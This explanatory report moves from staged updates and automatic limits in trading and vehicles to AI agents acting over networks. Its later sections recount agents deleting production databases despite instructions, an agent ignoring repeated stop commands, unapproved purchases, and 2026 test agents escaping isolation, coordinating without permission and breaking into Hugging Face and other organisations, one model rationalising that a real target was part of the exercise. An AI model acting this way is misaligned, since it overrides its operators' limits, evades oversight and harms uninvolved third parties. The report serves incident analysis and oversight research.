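On average, the first failure comes after 10,000 trips, whether 30 cars make them or 3,000. Releasing an update in stages therefore doesn't prevent the first failure, but it reduces the number that follow while people work out what has happened. It also delays any improvement in the update, since a company that keeps it on 30 cars for 40 days withholds it from the other 2,970.

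A company may also see failures without recognising that the update caused them. Suppose the old software causes two failures in every 10,000 trips, and the update adds one more of the same kind. In 30,000 trips the company should expect six failures with the old software and nine with the new. But the old software would produce nine or more about 15% of the time by chance alone, so nine failures would not prove that the update was at fault. The company would need more trips, or a person to examine each failure and find its cause.

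The formula doesn't work when trips are not independent. Suppose a defect appears only in heavy rain, which falls on one day in 100. A four-day trial on 300 cars has about a 4% chance of including a rainy day. In the other 96% of cases, the company would complete 30,000 trips without a failure and, by the formula, be about 95% confident that it had no such defect, even though none of those trips took place in heavy rain. Adding cars in the same city wouldn't help, because they would all have the same weather.

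A defect that depends on a date is worse still, because no number of trips before that date can reveal it. Knight's staged installation failed partly for this reason. The new software was on the other servers for several days, but orders carrying the flag did not arrive until the programme opened on 1 August, so the server that Knight had missed could not malfunction before then.

Engineers can look for such defects before the weather or date that triggers them arrives. They can set a test machine's clock forward, replay sensor data from past storms, or choose the first cars from cities with different climates. The guidance from CISA and its partners also recommends planning for a variety of platforms and devices, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Bernardi and colleagues favour formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program has certain properties.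 A proof can cover every date at once, which no trial can do, but it covers only the properties that somebody specified, and it would not reveal that a technician had missed a server.

### Limits that act before people can

Knight needed a way to stop its router without waiting for a diagnosis. Engineers can choose from several kinds of automatic limit, but any of them can also trigger when nothing is wrong.

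| Limit | What it does | Cost of a wrong trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Blocks further actions after too many in a set time | Refuses legitimate work, often at the busiest moment |
| Watchdog timer | Restarts or shuts down a computer when its software stops sending a regular signal | Interrupts a working machine, possibly while it is moving |
| Geographic restriction | Keeps a vehicle or drone out of a marked area | Cuts people off from places the machine could have served safely |
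| Trading pause | Stops trades for a set time when prices move too sharply | Delays trades and may send them to another market |

A geographic restriction works automatically only after someone has set its boundary. Waymo restricted its whole fleet within a day of the San Antonio flood, but people first had to notice the problem and decide where the cars should not go.

The best-measured example of an automatic limit comes from the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, a large investor's program sold $1.9 billion of E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and the price fell rapidly. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then began to recover. The timings come from the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding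 the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), in a passage that Mother Jones (2010) quotes.

The pause interrupted a chain reaction. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. The exchange's system checks for stop-loss orders that would move the price outside a permitted range, and halts trading before they go through. During the halt, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). The five-second pause therefore let sellers withdraw and buyers come in at a price that was no longer moving.

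The investor's program, the original cause, kept selling after the pause until 2:51, by then into a rising market, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Nobody can know whether the price would have turned around without the pause, but the evidence that the pause helped is strong for a single event. The E-Mini reached its lowest point of the day exactly when trading stopped, and the regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest rose during those five seconds.

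A limit on one part of a coupled system can move the trouble to another part, as may have happened that same afternoon. A second shortage of buyers, this time for individual shares, began at about 2:45. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading when prices moved sharply, but other exchanges did not use it. Traders who met a delay in New York could send their orders to exchanges with fewer buyers. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, regulators suggested in a preliminary report that slowing one exchange alone had made the disruption worse.

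An automatic limit would have prevented most of Knight's loss. The account that received the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to the router. If the unwanted positions grew evenly to their total of $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million in less than a second, and even a hypothetical limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would then have lost about $7 million. According to SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the agency's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

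Whether a limit is worth having depends on how much a wrong halt costs. Suppose a broker expects one accident like Knight's every ten years, a limit would save it $400 million each time, and each wrong halt costs $100,000 in lost business. The limit would pay for itself even with nearly 400 wrong halts a year, although staff would probably disable it long before it reached that many.

Halting a moving vehicle's systems at the wrong time can injure someone. Resetting a computer is a normal way to clear a fault and does little harm in a parked car, but after the Jeep update, a reset at 70 mph left the driver without power. A limit for a vehicle should therefore trigger a fallback instead of switching something off.

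### Repair through the same channel

The channel that delivers a faulty update can also deliver its repair, which is a strong argument for connecting machines. Before remote updates, a software repair meant a visit to a workshop. Halder and colleagues cite a Volvo recall of 59,000 cars whose engine and electrical system could shut down on the road because of a software fault. They argue that remote updates could have avoided recalls like this. Remote updates could have spared owners the workshop visit, but the defect would still have been dangerous until the update arrived.

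Two Jeep recalls from the same autumn show how much the speed of a correction can vary. Both the Wrangler and the Grand Cherokee plug-in hybrid had software faults that could cut drive power. The Wrangler correction began to reach vehicles the day after the faulty update. For the Grand Cherokee, NHTSA first asked FCA US for information on 1 May 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V576* (2025), and the company filed its recall in September. On 14 October, 166 days after NHTSA's first request, the company wrote to owners and asked them to bring their vehicles to a dealer. AutoSoftToday's *Loss of Drive Power*, an unofficial, undated listing, gives 91,787 affected vehicles and a completion rate of about 58%. If that is right, nearly 39,000 still had the fault.

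Connection explains only part of this difference. The Wrangler's trouble started immediately after an update, so engineers could guess the cause and go back to the previous version without understanding the fault. The Grand Cherokee's trouble did not follow a recent update, and FCA US spent the summer identifying the ways the vehicle could fail. A remote update would have saved owners a trip to the dealer, but it would not have shortened the months of investigation.

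A repair also spreads no faster than the machines check for it. In the earlier model, machines that check once a day are well protected against a bad update that the company withdraws within 78 minutes. But a day after the company sends out a repair, 37% of the machines that received the bad update still have it, and after three days 5% do. Repairs reach cars particularly slowly because, as Halder and colleagues note, some cars stand unused for days in underground car parks with no signal.

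A company can avoid part of this trade-off by releasing new software in stages, with the owner's consent, but restoring a proven earlier version on every affected machine at once. FCA US did roughly this when it made owners click to install the update but restored the old version automatically. Knight's experience is a reason to test rollbacks too, and CrowdStrike added such tests to its plans after the crash.

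None of this helps a machine that can no longer connect. The software that fetches updates therefore has to keep working even when the software it updates has failed. One common design stores two complete versions of the software on the machine and returns to the older one if the newer fails to start. With this design, a computer that keeps crashing could recover without a technician, provided the faulty file is among those the machine restores. It would not have helped the driver on the interstate, whose Jeep started normally and failed later.

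## Do limits on reach hold for AI agents that act over networks?

Each Jeep that received the faulty update could endanger only the traffic around it. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in steps by running commands, using websites or changing files. Its reach depends less on physical location than on its permissions (what it may read or change), network settings (which computers it can contact) and credentials (the passwords and keys that make other systems accept its commands). A mistake in its permissions, network settings or credentials can immediately extend that reach.

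*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent doing routine work on a test system. The agent had a key that was meant for managing web addresses but also let it destroy live data. It deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds.

In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned a bug to Kiro, the company's coding agent. Kiro deleted and recreated the system it was working on, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but the rule didn't apply to Kiro because it had inherited the engineer's elevated access.

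Written instructions limit an agent much less reliably than permissions do. A company founder told Replit's coding agent to change nothing during a freeze, and it deleted the production database anyway. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. It could not have bought them without any means of payment.

Williams and Yampolskiy claim that AI can do harm only with the power people place directly in its control. Their claim still fits these cases, but the people involved had handed over more power than they realised.

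### The study of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues searched two public collections of AI failures, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as they stood on 17 June 2026. They found 979 possible cases among 3,754 records. They removed duplicates, checked the rest against news reports, and excluded cases with no real agent, no actual harm or no failure between an agent and the people around it. This left 695 incidents. Two of the researchers sorted them using 12 types of failure developed from the cases, and both independently coded the same fifth of the incidents. Their agreement on the types of failure ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

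This study uses the word "agent" broadly. Its 695 incidents include unwanted sexual advances by chatbots, a voice assistant playing loud music at 2 a.m. until police unplugged it, and a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. In the 453 low-autonomy cases, a person took part in each step. In the 242 high-autonomy cases, the agent led the work while people delegated, approved or watched.

| Type of failure | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
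|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or properly repair the harm | 42 | 22 | 20 |

One incident can count under several types, so the first three rows together cover between 152 and 254 of the 695 incidents. People eventually found the errors in the first row, since the collections include only errors that were found. For example, Lovable's website-building agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with this flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

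The contrast is sharpest in the second row, where 54 of the 60 cases involved high autonomy. The PocketOS deletion fits this pattern, since no supervisor can respond usefully within nine seconds of an unexpected command. More time doesn't help if the stop command fails. A Meta employee who works on AI alignment watched an agent delete her e-mails and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and shut it down.

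These counts cannot show how often agents fail in use, and Wang and colleagues don't claim they do. Companies rarely publicise mistakes that an employee caught in time, so intervention looks less successful than it is. Detection looks better than it is because the counts also leave out failures that nobody has noticed. The collections probably overrepresent severe harm, consumer products and events reported in English. Most high-autonomy cases are recent, so differences between the two columns may partly reflect newer products.

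The search also missed some incidents. When the researchers checked 280 of the records it had passed over, 23 qualified. At that rate, it missed about 230 incidents in total, though none of the 23 required a new type of failure. Nor could the search have found incidents that were still unknown. By 17 June, one of Anthropic's Claude models had already broken into a real organisation during a test, but Anthropic did not find out for another five weeks.

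### How long the 2026 break-ins went unnoticed

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had been testing the models' hacking skills in environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's models got into three organisations that the company did not name.

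The dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Earliest in April | 11 to 13 July |
| Victim noticed | Two had not noticed; the third is unknown | Between 13 and 16 July |
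| AI company found its models responsible | 24 July | 20 July |
| AI company told the public | 30 July | 21 July |
| First break-in to discovery | 85 to 114 days | 9 days |
| Discovery to disclosure | 6 days | 1 day |

Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. It noticed the intrusion within five days of the first break-in, using automated analysis of its security records. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

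Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic started a review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified all three of its incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Someone who read the transcripts of 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one of the six. Anthropic says that monitoring the tests in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

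OpenAI had more warning. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission and using the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service, and OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the agents' earlier communication was.

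On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to its own agents, which by then had gained administrator access to part of its research systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day.

In June, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation but saw no need to. The Meta employee knew what was wrong, but her stop commands did not work.

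### What the break-ins harmed

In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, the model obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, the model published a harmful program that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company that had nothing to do with the test, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the third, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

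The attack on Hugging Face involved far more agents. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

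### Whether these were malfunctions

The break-ins count as malfunctions in the broad sense, because neither company intended them. But no part had broken, and the models were pursuing the tasks they had been given. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model act as its developers want. The test instructions told the models to break into a system and stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access without Anthropic or its testing partner knowing.

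OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) calls this a malfunction and attributes it to the misconfiguration. It is an entry in an incident monitor whose text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. OpenAI blames its models more directly. It says their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the breach as much an alignment failure as a security failure.

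Anthropic's explanation best fits the model that stopped once it concluded that its target was real. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but did not stop because of this. In two of those runs, it dismissed the concern in its written reasoning by treating the real company as part of the exercise.

The distinction matters for estimating the risk because a broken sensor doesn't look for a way around a safeguard. OpenAI had finished rebuilding the affected internal service by 8 July, and the agents regained internet access the same day. Williams and Yampolskiy's claim doesn't hold here, because the agents used access that nobody had given them, even by mistake. An estimate of an agent's reach should therefore include access it could gain for itself.

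An agent acting over a network also loses very little when an attempt fails and can try again, whereas a drone that hits a crane cannot. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed. If each action had only a one in 5,000 chance of success, independent of the others, there would still be about a 97% chance that at least one would succeed.

### What carries over from vehicles

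Agents running the same model can share a defect, as Waymo's cars do. A problem can also spread from one agent to others, which did not happen with the cars. METR told Forlini that once one of OpenAI's agents had found a way to get data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours.

People can also be slow to recognise problems with AI agents. Like the Therac-25 overdoses, Anthropic's incidents continued until someone realised what to look for, and the remaining work then took a day or so. An order to stop testing is as quick as Waymo's restriction after the San Antonio flood, and it doesn't strand people on a ring road as stopping vehicles can.

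But stopping an agent doesn't restore deleted files or take back copied data. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials. The person harmed may have no connection to the agent. In one of the 695 incidents, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not put them back.

Vehicle fleets also grow slowly because someone has to build each car, while a company with enough computing power can start another thousand copies of an agent without building anything. Each copy can act on distant systems as easily as on nearby ones, so the company doesn't have to send anything to a new city for its agents to act there.

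Computing power still limits agents to some extent, as fuel limits a drone. OpenAI says that agents with very large allowances for reasoning were mainly responsible for the incident. They kept working on tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A smaller allowance would have stopped agents before anyone had diagnosed the problem, as automatic limits on trading do, but it would also have cut short some legitimate attempts at difficult tasks.

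### Tests with reduced safeguards

There are good reasons not to treat the July disclosures as a forecast of what ordinary products will do. Both companies had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. The lasting harm also appears limited. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model stopped by itself, but it says even this model went too far before stopping, and it warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

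This reply is less reassuring about reach, because a test with reduced safeguards is safe only if the agent cannot get out, and in these cases the containment failed. A model can also misuse access it was meant to have. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, again with reduced safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The PocketOS deletion and the Amazon outage happened outside safety tests and involved coding agents doing ordinary work.

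The agents' own behaviour also helped limit the harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud systems was marked as a simulation and so changed nothing. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's agents had gained full control of at least one production server, so a less cautious agent with the same access might have done far more damage.
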